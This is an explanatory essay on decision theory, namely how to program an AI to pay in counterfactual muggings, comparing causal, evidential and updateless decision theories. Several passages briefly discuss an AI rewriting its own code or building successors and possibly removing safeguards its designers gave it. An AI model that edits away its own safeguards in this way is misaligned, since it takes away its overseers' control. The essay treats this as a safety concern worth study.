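# Programming an AI to pay in counterfactual muggings

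## What is a counterfactual mugging, and what must the designer decide?

A counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A highly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. After the coin lands tails, Omega explains the setup and the result to the agent. Should the agent pay?

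Vladimir Nesov posed the case in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. That July, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, listed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* among problems for which he had no general theory. Yudkowsky swapped the sides of the coin and raised the sums, and later writers have made other changes. In the standard case, as in Nesov's, Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails and may pay $10,000 if it lands heads. The losing branch is the course of events in which Omega asks for money, and the winning branch is the one in which Omega may pay out.

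### The stipulations

Nesov's setup rules out most of the easy ways to avoid the problem. The coin is fair. The agent knows that Omega is honest, so it cannot refuse on the ground that this is probably a con. When early readers raised Omega's demand from $100 to fifteen human lives, one reply was that the agent should sooner conclude that it had gone insane. That may be right, but it changes the problem. Even when the coin lands heads and Omega doesn't ask for the money, Omega can work out what the agent would have done on tails. Handing over the money has no further effects. The agent will never meet Omega again, and it has no warning, because it learns about the game and the result of the toss at the same time.

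The ban on repetition matters because an agent that expects more rounds can treat today's payment as a way of improving its chances in the next one, a reason to pay that it lacks in the one-off case. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the case, Yudkowsky argued that most people say yes to paying once Omega is a regular part of the environment. An everyday version offered by a reader of Nesov's post has a similar complication. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your door with its last two $100 tickets, one of which must win $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you would owe Bob $100, but another pointed out that you have a long friendship with Bob, and the $100 is partly an investment in it.

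Nesov also specified that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A quantum coin would land heads in some worlds and tails in others, so an agent that pays might tell itself that another copy of it is collecting $10,000. With Nesov's coin, "branch" means only a course of events that was possible as far as anyone knew, and there may be nobody in the winning branch to receive the reward.

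Finally, decision theorists usually assume that the value of money is linear, so $10,000 is worth exactly a hundred times as much as $100. Under this assumption, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, by Nesov's calculation. If the assumption doesn't hold, an agent that needed its last $100 to stay alive could sensibly turn the gamble down even before the toss.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a card game that they consider equivalent to a counterfactual mugging but that doesn't need an implausible being like Omega. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it. A second player, who knows how Alice thinks but cannot see the card unless she shows it, then states an honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces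 her loss to zero, so showing it looks obviously right. But if Alice always shows low cards, the other player can infer that a hidden card is high, and every high card costs her a dollar. She then loses an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card. Always hiding means giving up 25 cents when she draws a low card for the sake of a high card she did not draw.

### Three kinds of agent

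Decision theorists have terms for the difference between Alice before the draw and Alice with the card in her hand. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing some piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds after taking that evidence into account. The prior probability that Omega's coin landed heads is one half, and the posterior after Omega reports tails is zero. Judging a choice ex ante means judging it before the relevant facts are known, and judging it ex post means judging it afterwards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "if Omega reports tails and asks for $100, pay".

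The two best-known decision theories both choose by the posterior. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes them as a single formula with a gap in it. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · u(*w*),

where the sum runs over every way *w* the world might be, u(*w*) is how much the agent values that world, and cr(*w* : *a*) is a weight still to be filled in. Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it with the agent's probability for *w* given that it does *a*, and so ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses, roughly, the probability that *w* would come about if the agent were to do *a*, and so ranks acts by what they cause.

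EDT and CDT famously disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the agent to also take a second box that holds $1,000. EDT favours taking one box because doing so is good evidence that the million is there, while CDT favours taking both because the choice cannot change what is already inside. In the counterfactual mugging, both theories favour refusing to pay. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so every world with a $10,000 reward has probability zero whatever the agent does. Paying therefore neither causes a reward nor is evidence of one. CDT and EDT agents are both updateful, meaning that they choose each act by their current posterior.

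An updateless agent pays because it finds the best policy according to a fixed prior, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it has observed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the policy as a mapping from observations to actions, and contrasts this approach with that of a CDT or EDT agent, which searches for the best action in the current moment. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the first version of this approach, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, five months after Nesov's post, and used the counterfactual mugging as its first worked example.

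### What the designer knows and what the AI knows

If the agent is a computer program, its designer chooses a disposition rather than an act. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) describe programming self-driving cars and other autonomous systems as giving them dispositions, which they may act on once, many times or never. In the standard case, the agent has a decision to make only when it is told that the coin landed tails and asked for $100, so the designer has two programs to choose between, one that pays and one that refuses.

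If a designer writes the program for a thousand machines, each of which will meet Omega once, about five hundred of them will be asked for money. The designer can't tell which five hundred, so can't program the machines in the winning branch to pay and the machines in the losing branch to refuse. (The first instruction would have no effect anyway, since nobody asks a machine in the winning branch for money.) The same is true of a single machine, because the designer has to finish the program before anybody knows which way its meeting with Omega will go.

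The designer writes the program without knowing how the coin lands, but the AI knows the result before it has to pay. Omega asks for payment only on tails and tells the AI this, so the AI knows that the $10,000 is out of reach. The phrase "an AI that pays in muggings that cannot yet be identified as counterfactual" therefore fits the designer's view of the problem but not the AI's when it pays. An AI instructed to pay only while unsure of the coin would never pay in the standard case, and a reliable predictor would foresee this and never reward it. To collect anything on heads, the AI must be programmed to pay even when it knows it will lose money by doing so.

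Francis and Karhu describe a medical case with the same gap in knowledge. Three unconscious patients share a disease that will soon enter one of three equally likely stages. Each stage spares a different patient, depending on blood type, and kills the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the one who would have lived, and a robot must give it to all three patients or to none. Once the stage is known, giving the drug means killing an identifiable person to save two others, and most people balk at that. Before the stage is known, programming the robot to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that it is permissible to program the robot to give the drug, even though it would be wrong for a person at the bedside to give it.

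The drug case resembles the mugging only in part. Their question is a moral one about harm to different people, and the drug does save two lives when the robot gives it, while the AI's $100 buys nothing. Another of their examples is closer to the mugging in this last respect. A police force announces that its robot negotiators will answer any hostage-taking with lethal force, even against the hostages. Carrying out the threat would be monstrous, but kidnappers who know how the robots work take no hostages. There, as with Omega, the benefit comes from other agents' knowledge of the program, and the act itself brings only loss.

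### Three questions that run together

"Should the AI pay?" can mean at least three things.

Whether the AI should pay can be a question about which program does best, judged by what the designer knows beforehand. The answer depends partly on whom the AI is likely to meet. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused to pay Omega. If the AI will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a paying program earns $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and a refusing one earns $10,000 × *p*. Paying does better if *p* is below about a third, so the designer can choose from the odds and payoffs without deciding what rationality is.

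The problem can also be a question about which act is rational for an agent that already knows the coin landed tails. In its actual situation, this agent would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing, and there is deep philosophical disagreement about whether it should pay. Settling what to program does not settle this question, though people often argue as if it did. Francis and Karhu call the moral form of that assumption the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that one may program a machine to do something if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it in the same situation. Their cases are meant to refute it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes a similar distinction within decision theory. It proposes keeping the word "rational" for the theory of acts and using a separate "commitment theory" to study what an agent would do well to bind itself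 to. On that view, someone can consistently believe that paying Omega is irrational and still want to be an agent that pays.

Or it can be a question about whether the AI would keep a disposition to pay. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to rewrite its own code or build a successor, and a disposition that it would remove at the first opportunity is of little use to its designer. Yudkowsky argued for paying on the grounds that an agent that expects many such problems, and can modify itself, will turn itself into an agent that pays. The LessWrong wiki entry on UDT treats this as a safety matter, because an AI whose plans conflict with its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent "tile", meaning that the agent has no reason to change them in itself or its successors. His concern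 is that an AI might start with a safeguard and later be motivated to remove it.

Philosophers asked a version of this question before anyone on LessWrong did. In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked when a decision rule is self-recommending, meaning that it selects itself when used to choose among decision rules. Meacham sets aside cases in which an agent has a special reason to distrust its later self, such as expecting to forget things, change its values, or lapse, and finds that CDT and EDT still sometimes fail the test. EDT fails in a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The EDT agent can see what is in each box, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this, so the million is usually missing. A rule of taking only the first box, whatever the agent sees, does far better when judged beforehand by EDT's own standard.

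Whether an AI keeps a disposition to pay can also depend on when it reviews its code. An updateful AI that learns of Omega's game before the coin toss has every reason to install the disposition. If the same AI can edit its code after hearing "tails" but before handing over the money, it has every reason to delete it. An updateless AI would leave its code alone both times, because it still judges by the prior.

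### What almost everyone accepts

LessWrong's entry on the mugging reports general agreement that an agent should precommit if it can, by taking some step now that binds its later choice. Nesov's example was a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. After signing, even a strict CDT agent pays, because $100 is less than $1,000. Precommitment also helps with the transparent boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) notes that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to taking one box if they knew about the problem in advance. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) estimates that this commitment would raise their expected winnings to about $990,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

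The dispute is over whether an agent that did not precommit should pay. Nesov's case involves such an agent because it gets no notice. One early reader argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays on tails, you should pay when tails comes up. Another answered that the coin has already been tossed, the agent has lost, and paying now cannot win it the $10,000. Academic philosophers have had much the same argument about binding in general. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when standard decision theory leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the fault lies with that inability, not with the theory. Meacham thinks this excuses the theory too easily.

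A designer can precommit by writing, before any coin is tossed, a program that pays, so the decision seems at first to fall within the part of the problem that people agree on. But *Functional Decision Theory* objects to relying on case-by-case precommitments, because they require foresight, which Nesov's agent lacks, and can use up resources. A designer who has never heard of Omega cannot write code specifically for Omega, and the AI that later meets Omega will have made no promise of its own.

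## Why does the best plan made in advance differ from the best act afterwards?

Before the toss, a designer comparing the two programs has to average over both results. The paying program loses $100 if the coin lands tails and collects $10,000 if it lands heads, so its expected value is

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

Before the toss, the refusing program's expected value is zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth zero. Both calculations are correct and use the same payoffs. They differ only in the probability of heads, which is one half before the toss and zero after it.

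### How good the odds have to be

Paying remains the better plan at much worse odds than Nesov's. If the coin is biased and the losing branch has probability *q*, the paying program expects (1 − *q*) × $10,000 − *q* × $100, which is positive as long as *q* is below 100/101, or about 0.990. Even with a coin that lands tails 98 times in 100, the program gains $102 on average. The limit on *q* depends on the stakes, and falls to 10/11, or about 0.91, in the version Demski uses, which has a $10 payment and a $100 reward.

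The predictor doesn't have to be very good either. Let *a* be its accuracy, the same for agents that pay and agents that refuse. With a fair coin, the paying program now expects ½ × *a* × $10,000 − $50. The refusing program expects ½ × (1 − *a*) × $10,000, because the predictor sometimes rewards it by mistake. Paying is the better plan if

$5,000 × (2*a* − 1) > $50,

which means that *a* must be above 0.505. A predictor that does slightly better than guessing is enough.

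It matters here that the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers. A predictor that expects everybody to pay is right about every payer, but it rewards refusers just as often, so paying gains nothing. The designer needs to know how much more often the predictor expects payment from payers than from refusers. At these stakes and with a fair coin, the difference has to be more than one percentage point for paying to be the better plan.

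An agent that has already seen the coin land tails gives tails a probability of 1. Setting *q* to 1 in the first formula gives −$100, however accurate the predictor is.

### When planning and updating agree

For most decisions, the best plan made in advance is also the best act afterwards. Someone who plans in the evening to take an umbrella if it is raining in the morning will do the same thing as someone who looks out of the window in the morning and decides then.

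Let *p*(*o*) be the prior probability that the agent makes observation *o*, and let π(*o*) be the act that policy π prescribes for it. Suppose that the payoff U depends only on what the world *w* is like and on the act the agent takes there. Then the expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σₒ *p*(*o*) × [ Σ_w *p*(*w* | *o*) × U(π(*o*), *w*) ].

The part in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of the act π(*o*) for an agent that has observed *o*. Each act appears in only one bracket, and the agent cannot change the weight *p*(*o*) in front of that bracket, so the planner maximizes the total by maximizing each bracket separately. An updateful agent that has observed *o* maximizes the same bracket, so the best plan consists of the acts that will look best at the time.

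*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a proof along these lines that P. M. Brown published in 1976. Conditionalisation is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. After learning *E*, the agent sets its probability for anything to its old probability for that thing given *E*. For each possible piece of evidence, Brown takes the act that is best by the conditionalised probabilities and weights its expected utility by the prior probability of that evidence. He then adds up the results. No other way of updating leads to acts with a higher total, and any rule that would lead the agent away from a uniquely best act does strictly worse.

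The mugging breaks the assumption about payoffs. Write T for being told "tails" and asked for money, and H for whatever the agent sees on heads. The only act that matters is π(T), and the expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = ½ × U(π(T), tails) + ½ × U(π(T), heads).

The best plan and the best act differ because of the last term, which is a payoff on heads that depends on an act the agent takes only on tails. The planner counts both terms when choosing π(T). An agent that has updated on tails gives the last term a weight of zero, so it no longer has a reason to pay.

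Brown's proof would still not apply if we counted Omega's prediction as part of the world. The payoff would then depend only on the act and the world, as the assumption requires, but the probability of a world in which Omega predicts payment would depend on the agent's policy. The proof requires these probabilities to stay the same whichever policy the agent adopts.

Demski gives a condition that covers both of these failures. Let φ be the statement that the agent responds to its observation in a certain way. Its expected utility splits into branches:

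E(*u* | φ) = Σₒ *p*(*o* | φ) × E(*u* | φ, *o*).

An updateless agent acts just as if it had updated when it thinks its response to an observation has a negligible effect on the payoffs in other branches and on the probabilities of the branches. (Demski credits Wei Dai with making a similar point in 2009.) So an updateless AI would take the umbrella on the same mornings as an AI that updates.

An agent may have to update on some facts and not on others. In one of Demski's examples, Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose that, if the last toss lands heads, Omega considers only what the agent would have done if the same practice tosses had been followed by tails. The agent should then use the practice tosses to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of tails is above the threshold.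 At the standard stakes, even if every practice toss landed tails, the agent would have to see a hundred of them before refusing became the better policy.

In another version, Omega's reward depends on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then treat the last toss as fair, because the coin's possible biases average out to fair, and pay no matter which practice tosses it saw. In both versions, the agent should ignore the result of the last toss when deciding. Whether it should learn from the practice tosses depends on whether Omega takes them into account.

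A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, another piece by Demski, made a related point about Savage's theorem, a standard foundation of expected utility theory. An "act" in the theorem can be any function from what the agent doesn't control to what it cares about, so a whole strategy counts as an act. The theorem also requires that the merit of doing something in one state not depend on what the agent would do in another. In the mugging, strategies meet this requirement but single actions don't. This supports evaluating strategies when the designer plans, though it doesn't settle whether an agent that has already lost the toss is bound by the result.

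### Beliefs and free information

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) gives a reason to think that an agent should update its beliefs even if doing so leads to worse results in the mugging. Greaves and Wallace score an agent's probabilities directly, with an "epistemic utility" that depends on the actual state of the world and on those probabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises the expected score. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* requires the scoring rule to satisfy "strong propriety", which means roughly that an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any alternative.

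The theorem has the same structure as Brown's, because the score in each world depends on the beliefs the agent holds there. It could fail with an Omega that pays $10,000 if the coin lands heads, but only if the agent, when told "tails", would have gone on believing that heads had a probability of one half. A planner who cared about money would then want the agent to hold a false belief after tails. But the Omega in the standard case rewards payment, whatever the agent believes, so an AI can be certain that the coin landed tails and still hand over the $100. "Updateless" describes the probabilities the AI uses to choose its acts, which can differ from its beliefs about the coin.

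Information has a value in decision theory as well as a truth. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse on average by looking at free evidence before it acts. If the agent looks, it can pick the best act for each possible result *e*. If it doesn't, it has to pick one act for all of them. In symbols,

Σₑ *p*(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *p*(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).

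An updateful agent in a counterfactual mugging can do worse by learning the result of the coin toss. Suppose Omega lets the agent choose whether to hear the result before it answers. If the agent doesn't hear it, it agrees to pay $100 if the coin lands tails, Omega predicts this, and the agent's expected gain is $4,950. If the agent hears the result first, it will refuse to pay on tails, Omega predicts that, and the expected gain is zero. Before the toss, the agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid hearing the result, even though the information is true, relevant and free.

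Good's theorem assumes that looking at evidence affects the agent's winnings only by letting it choose a better act. The payoffs of the acts and the probabilities of the possible results must be the same whether or not it looks. This assumption fails in a counterfactual mugging because the reward on heads depends on how the agent would respond to learning that the coin landed tails.

An updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning how the coin landed. It pays on tails whether or not it knows the result, so the arrangement is worth $4,950 to it either way. In a discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), one reader argued that people are wrong to picture updateless agents as afraid of information, since updatelessness is what stops information from harming them. The reader made an exception for cases where someone punishes the agent merely for having learned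 something. That exception doesn't apply here, because Omega cares only whether the agent would pay, not what it knows.

### A card game without a benefactor

The card game in *Embedded Agency* produces the same conflict with an opponent who only wants to guess well. Alice can show or hide her card. Her opponent then estimates the probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

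The guesser also has money at stake, losing *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. A guesser who believes that the card is high with probability *b* therefore expects to lose

*b* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*) × *p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *b*. Honesty is simply the guesser's best strategy. If the guesser knows how Alice thinks, her four possible policies cost her the following amounts.

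| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show neither card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show either card | 0¢ | $1 | 50¢ |

An updateful Alice shows her low cards and hides only her high ones, so hiding a card reveals that it is high as surely as showing it would.

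Alice can't avoid this by showing her low cards only some of the time. If she shows them with probability *s*, her average loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars. She loses 25 cents on average if she never shows them, about 33 cents if she shows half of them, and 50 cents if she shows them all. The guesser's estimates average one half under every policy, but Alice loses the square of the estimate, so estimates of zero and one cost her more on average than a constant estimate of one half.

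For this reason the card game has no equivalent of the 0.990 threshold. If low cards turn up with probability *q*, hiding every card costs Alice (1 − *q*)² dollars on average. Showing the low cards costs her 1 − *q* dollars, which is more unless every card is the same. As high cards become rarer, the guesser thinks a hidden card is less likely to be high, so hiding a low card costs Alice less.

The case for hiding a low card depends on the guesser's ability to work out what Alice would have done with it, much as the case for paying Omega depends on Omega's ability to predict. Suppose the guesser wrongly believed that Alice never shows a card, and so guessed one half whenever a card stayed hidden. She could then show her low cards and lose nothing, and hide her high ones and lose only 25 cents, for an average loss of 12.5 cents.

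Scott Garrabrant, who devised the card game, prefers it to the original problem. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, he feels that Omega is trying to trick the agent in the original, whereas in the card game the player creates the situation herself to keep a secret.

### Who ends up better off

A good plan also conflicts with a tempting act in two older problems. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a traveller is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is very good at reading people offers a lift to town, but only to someone who will pay on arrival. Once they reach town, the driver can't enforce the deal, and paying brings the traveller no further benefit. But a traveller who wouldn't pay in town will probably be left in the desert.

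The other case is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* analyses a version with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and fills the million-dollar box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Of a thousand agents that would take only the full box, about 990 find the million and take it. The other ten find the box empty and take the $1,000. Of a thousand agents that would take both boxes, about 990 find only the $1,000, and ten leave with $1,001,000. The first group averages $990,010 per agent and the second $11,000.

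If the predictor simply had to predict whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make every prediction false by taking one box if and only if the million is missing. Predicting how the agent would respond to one particular observation avoids this contradiction. Omega's prediction in the mugging has the same form, since it is about what the agent would do if told "tails".

In the box problem, the agent's response changes its chance of seeing a full box from 1% to 99%, while its payoff within each branch depends only on what it does there. In the mugging, each branch has probability one half whatever the agent's policy is, but what the agent does after tails changes its payoff after heads. In both problems, an agent loses the benefit of planning if it updates on what it sees before choosing. Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli point out in their causal-graphs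 paper that comparing policies instead of acts doesn't help if the agent still conditions on what it has seen. Given a full box, the best policy is to take both boxes, and given tails, the best policy is to refuse.

The problems differ in who benefits. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller who pays in town is glad to be there, and typically would not be there without the disposition to pay. In Newcomb's problem, most agents who leave the thousand-dollar box behind become millionaires. In the mugging, payers and refusers are asked for money equally often. Of a thousand payers, about five hundred lose $100 each, which leaves them worse off than refusers who got the same coin result, while the other five hundred win. If there is only one agent and one toss, and the agent is asked to pay, the only winner is a counterpart in a branch that did not happen.

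In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls cases like the mugging "mixed-upside", because the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In "all-upside" cases, updateless reasoning is better for the agent in the situation it is actually in. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. LessWrong's wiki entry classes Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside.

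One reader objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. In the mugging, the agent that is asked for money exists whatever it decides, while in Agent Simulates Predictor, a different choice would mean that the agent's situation never arose. Demski agreed and described the difference in terms of commitments instead. An all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. This distinction doesn't fully hold if the predictor makes mistakes, because the ten agents that took both boxes and left with $1,001,000 did better than any agent that took one.

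Chris Leong and another LessWrong user independently proposed a symmetrical version of the mugging, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. It shows that a payoff can depend on another branch without leaving anybody worse off. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the opposite result. An updateful agent refuses both times, because its payment cannot affect the reward in the branch it is in, and ends up with nothing. An updateless agent pays and ends up with $9,900 either way.

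A designer can therefore recommend paying in the symmetrical version without knowing anything about the coin. In the ordinary mugging, paying is a good plan if the probability of tails is 0.98 and a bad one if it is 0.995, even with a perfect predictor. An AI that still pays after losing the toss is relying on the probabilities it started with.

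## How can a program keep commitments to situations nobody has listed?

The simplest program that pays Omega contains a list of precommitments. Each entry describes a situation and specifies an act, and the designer writes them all before the AI starts work. One entry might read: "If a reliable predictor tosses a coin, gets tails and asks for $100, pay." An AI with this entry pays on tails in the standard case, so it collects $10,000 on heads.

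The entry makes the AI pay even when tails had a probability of 0.995 and refusing is the better plan. The designer could add conditions about the coin's bias, the sums and the predictor's accuracy, but would then be writing out the expected-value calculation one case at a time. The entry also doesn't cover Alice's card game, which has no coin toss and no request for money. An AI with this list would show its low cards, even though *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to the mugging.

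Looser wording would cover cases in which paying is a mistake. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one such case, called counterfactual blackmail. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has written a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay. An AI that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse is never blackmailed.

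Omega and the researcher are both honest, reliable predictors who ask for money. The best program pays Omega and refuses the researcher, but a program that follows a list of commitments can do this only if its designer has thought of both cases.

Designers can't count on anticipating every situation. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced one on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that testing a system is not enough, and that its designers also need to understand why its method of choosing should work in situations they have not imagined.

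### Letting the AI rewrite itself

The designer could let the AI make its own commitments. An AI that can edit its own code has a reason to bind itself whenever it foresees a problem that its present decision theory handles badly. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. If the agent does nothing beforehand, it will defect because its choice cannot cause the copy to do anything. The copy will defect for the same reason, and each will score 1. If the agent instead rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change and each will score 2, so CDT itself recommends the rewrite.

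"Son of CDT" is a nickname for the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into, and "son of X" is the general term. Scott Garrabrant finds these agents unsatisfying to think about. They are opaque, because you have to work out which agent X would write and then what that agent would do, and you probably understand that agent much less well than you understand X. They also lack a justification of their own. If you had a good reason to want son of X, you could probably describe that agent without mentioning X.

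Replacing itself helps X only if it does so in time, even if the person building it has no objection. The builder might not object, because anyone who trusts X's decisions should presumably trust its decision to replace itself, and anyone who doesn't trust them has a problem whether or not X edits its code. But an AI that binds itself to one problem after another is still using a list, which it now writes itself. Nesov's agent hears about the game and the result together, so it has no chance to add the game to its list beforehand.

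According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent with more foresight should rewrite itself to always do what would have been best as judged from the moment of the rewrite. This more general rule covers muggings the agent has never heard of, as long as they begin after the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein say that such a rewrite keeps the agent's "optimization target" from changing. By this they mean its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. In the mugging, an updateful AI wants money just as much after the toss as before, but its target shifts because it stops counting the reward on heads. A designer who foresees this shift can give the AI a fixed target from the start, so that it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

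### Acting as if it had committed

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an AI does what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered that it might end up in its present situation. LessWrong's entry on UDT stresses that the AI doesn't need to have considered everything beforehand. If it meets Omega without warning, it can work out then which commitment would have looked best and act on it.

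*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose an agent sees the million, realises that it would have liked to commit to leaving the thousand behind, and leaves it. A predictor can foresee this as well as it can foresee obedience to a real commitment, so the agent gets the same results as one that bound itself. Meacham's dispute with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne about agents that cannot bind themselves matters less to a designer as a result, since an agent that already acts this way doesn't need to bind itself.

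Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport write out both of Dai's versions of the rule. Let σ stand for the AI's own policy, *p* for its fixed prior and *u* for its utility, and let "argmax" mean the option that gives the highest value. UDT 1.0 chooses the response to an observation *o* by

σ(*o*) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(*u* | σ(*o*) = *a*).

The condition on the right means "I respond to *o* by doing *a*". An EDT agent would use almost the same formula but also condition on having observed *o*.

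In the mugging, T is the situation in which the AI is told "tails" and asked for money. The AI compares E(*u* | σ(T) = pay), which is $4,950, with E(*u* | σ(T) = refuse), which is zero, so it pays. These are the same values the designer calculated before the toss, because the AI uses T to identify which response it is choosing, but not to rule out heads.

The formula also handles the cases that a list handles badly. If tails had a prior probability of 0.995, a policy of paying would have an expected value of −$49.50, so the AI refuses. If the researcher demands $100 million, the AI compares a policy of paying, under which the researcher releases the virus and collects the money, with a policy of refusing, under which the researcher does nothing. It refuses, even if it has seen the virus arrive. A CDT agent would pay at that point, because $100 million is less than $150 million.

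UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

σ = argmax_π Eₚ(*u* | σ = π).

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes this as an algorithm that does its main calculation before it looks at any input. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, it computes

EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where M(*f*, *E*) is the weight it gives to the course of events *E* if it implements *f*. It stores the mapping with the highest total. When an input arrives, it looks up the output and needs no further calculation. In the standard mugging there are only two mappings to compare, pay on T and refuse on T. Their values are again $4,950 and zero, so UDT 1.1 pays too.

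These formulas look circular because σ appears on both sides. Demski and his co-authors reply that a program can contain and reason about a description of its own code.

It is harder to say what an AI should expect from an act it is sure it won't take. If its prior gives paying a probability of zero, calculating the expected utility of paying requires dividing zero by zero. A small positive probability makes the expected utility defined, but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that always turns left because it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would expect other things to go wrong too. An AI could refuse to pay Omega for a similarly bad reason. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015, nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how a program should reason about what would happen if its output were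 different.

### Two changes, and why the AI needs both

An updateless agent differs from an updateful one in what it evaluates and in what it takes as given. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates these two differences using mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, for the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its causes. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule.

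A graph of the mugging needs nodes for the coin, the AI's decision rule, the prediction, the AI's act and the payoff. An arrow runs from the coin to the act, because the AI hears the result. The decision rule has an arrow to the act and another to the prediction, because Omega predicts how the AI would respond to tails. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction.

A CDT agent evaluates an act by imagining that something outside the graph sets it, which cuts the arrows into the act and leaves everything upstream unchanged. In the paper's notation, after tails it computes E(*u* | do(act), tails). The updateless version of CDT sets the decision rule instead of the act and drops the observation, so it computes E(*u* | do(rule)). An AI could also make only one of these changes. The table gives the value of paying minus the value of refusing for each combination.

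| What the AI evaluates | It conditions on tails | It ignores the result |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | −$100 | −$50 |
| Its decision rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

An AI that ignores the coin's result but evaluates its act treats the prediction as fixed, so it expects paying to cost $100 half the time and bring in nothing. An AI that evaluates its decision rule but conditions on tails recognizes that the rule affects the prediction, but the prediction matters only on heads, which the AI has ruled out.

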